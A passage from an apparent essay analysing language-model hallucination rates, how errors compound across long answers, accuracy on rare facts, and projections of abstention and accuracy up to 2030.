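Long answers have more room to improve. Many of the unsupported claims came from papers in PDF files that the models couldn't open, and developers can fix that. A model can also check each claim against its source before replying, and the cost of doing so should fall as computation gets cheaper. But each additional claim is another chance to misread something. If each claim had an independent 8% chance of failure, 63% of answers with 12 claims would still contain at least one failure.

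The rarest facts are the hardest to forecast. GPT-5.5 answered 20% of Li's seventh tier correctly. If its hallucination rate on that tier were within the 11% to 59% range measured for newer models on AA-Omniscience, it would give wrong answers to 9% to 47% of the questions. By 2030, accuracy on this tier could be from 25% to 50%, because nobody knows where the steep part of the curve begins. Most of the improvement will therefore have to come from models declining to answer more often, but they seem especially prone to guess about subjects they have seen only a few times.

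Nearly all of the tail lies beyond Li's test. In the earlier list of 10^12 facts, ten times as much text would raise the number of facts with 100 exposures from 53 million to 530 million, or 0.05% of the list. The weights of a model in 2030 will still lack the answers to most questions about village brass bands, and whether the model abstains on those questions will depend almost entirely on how its developer trained it.
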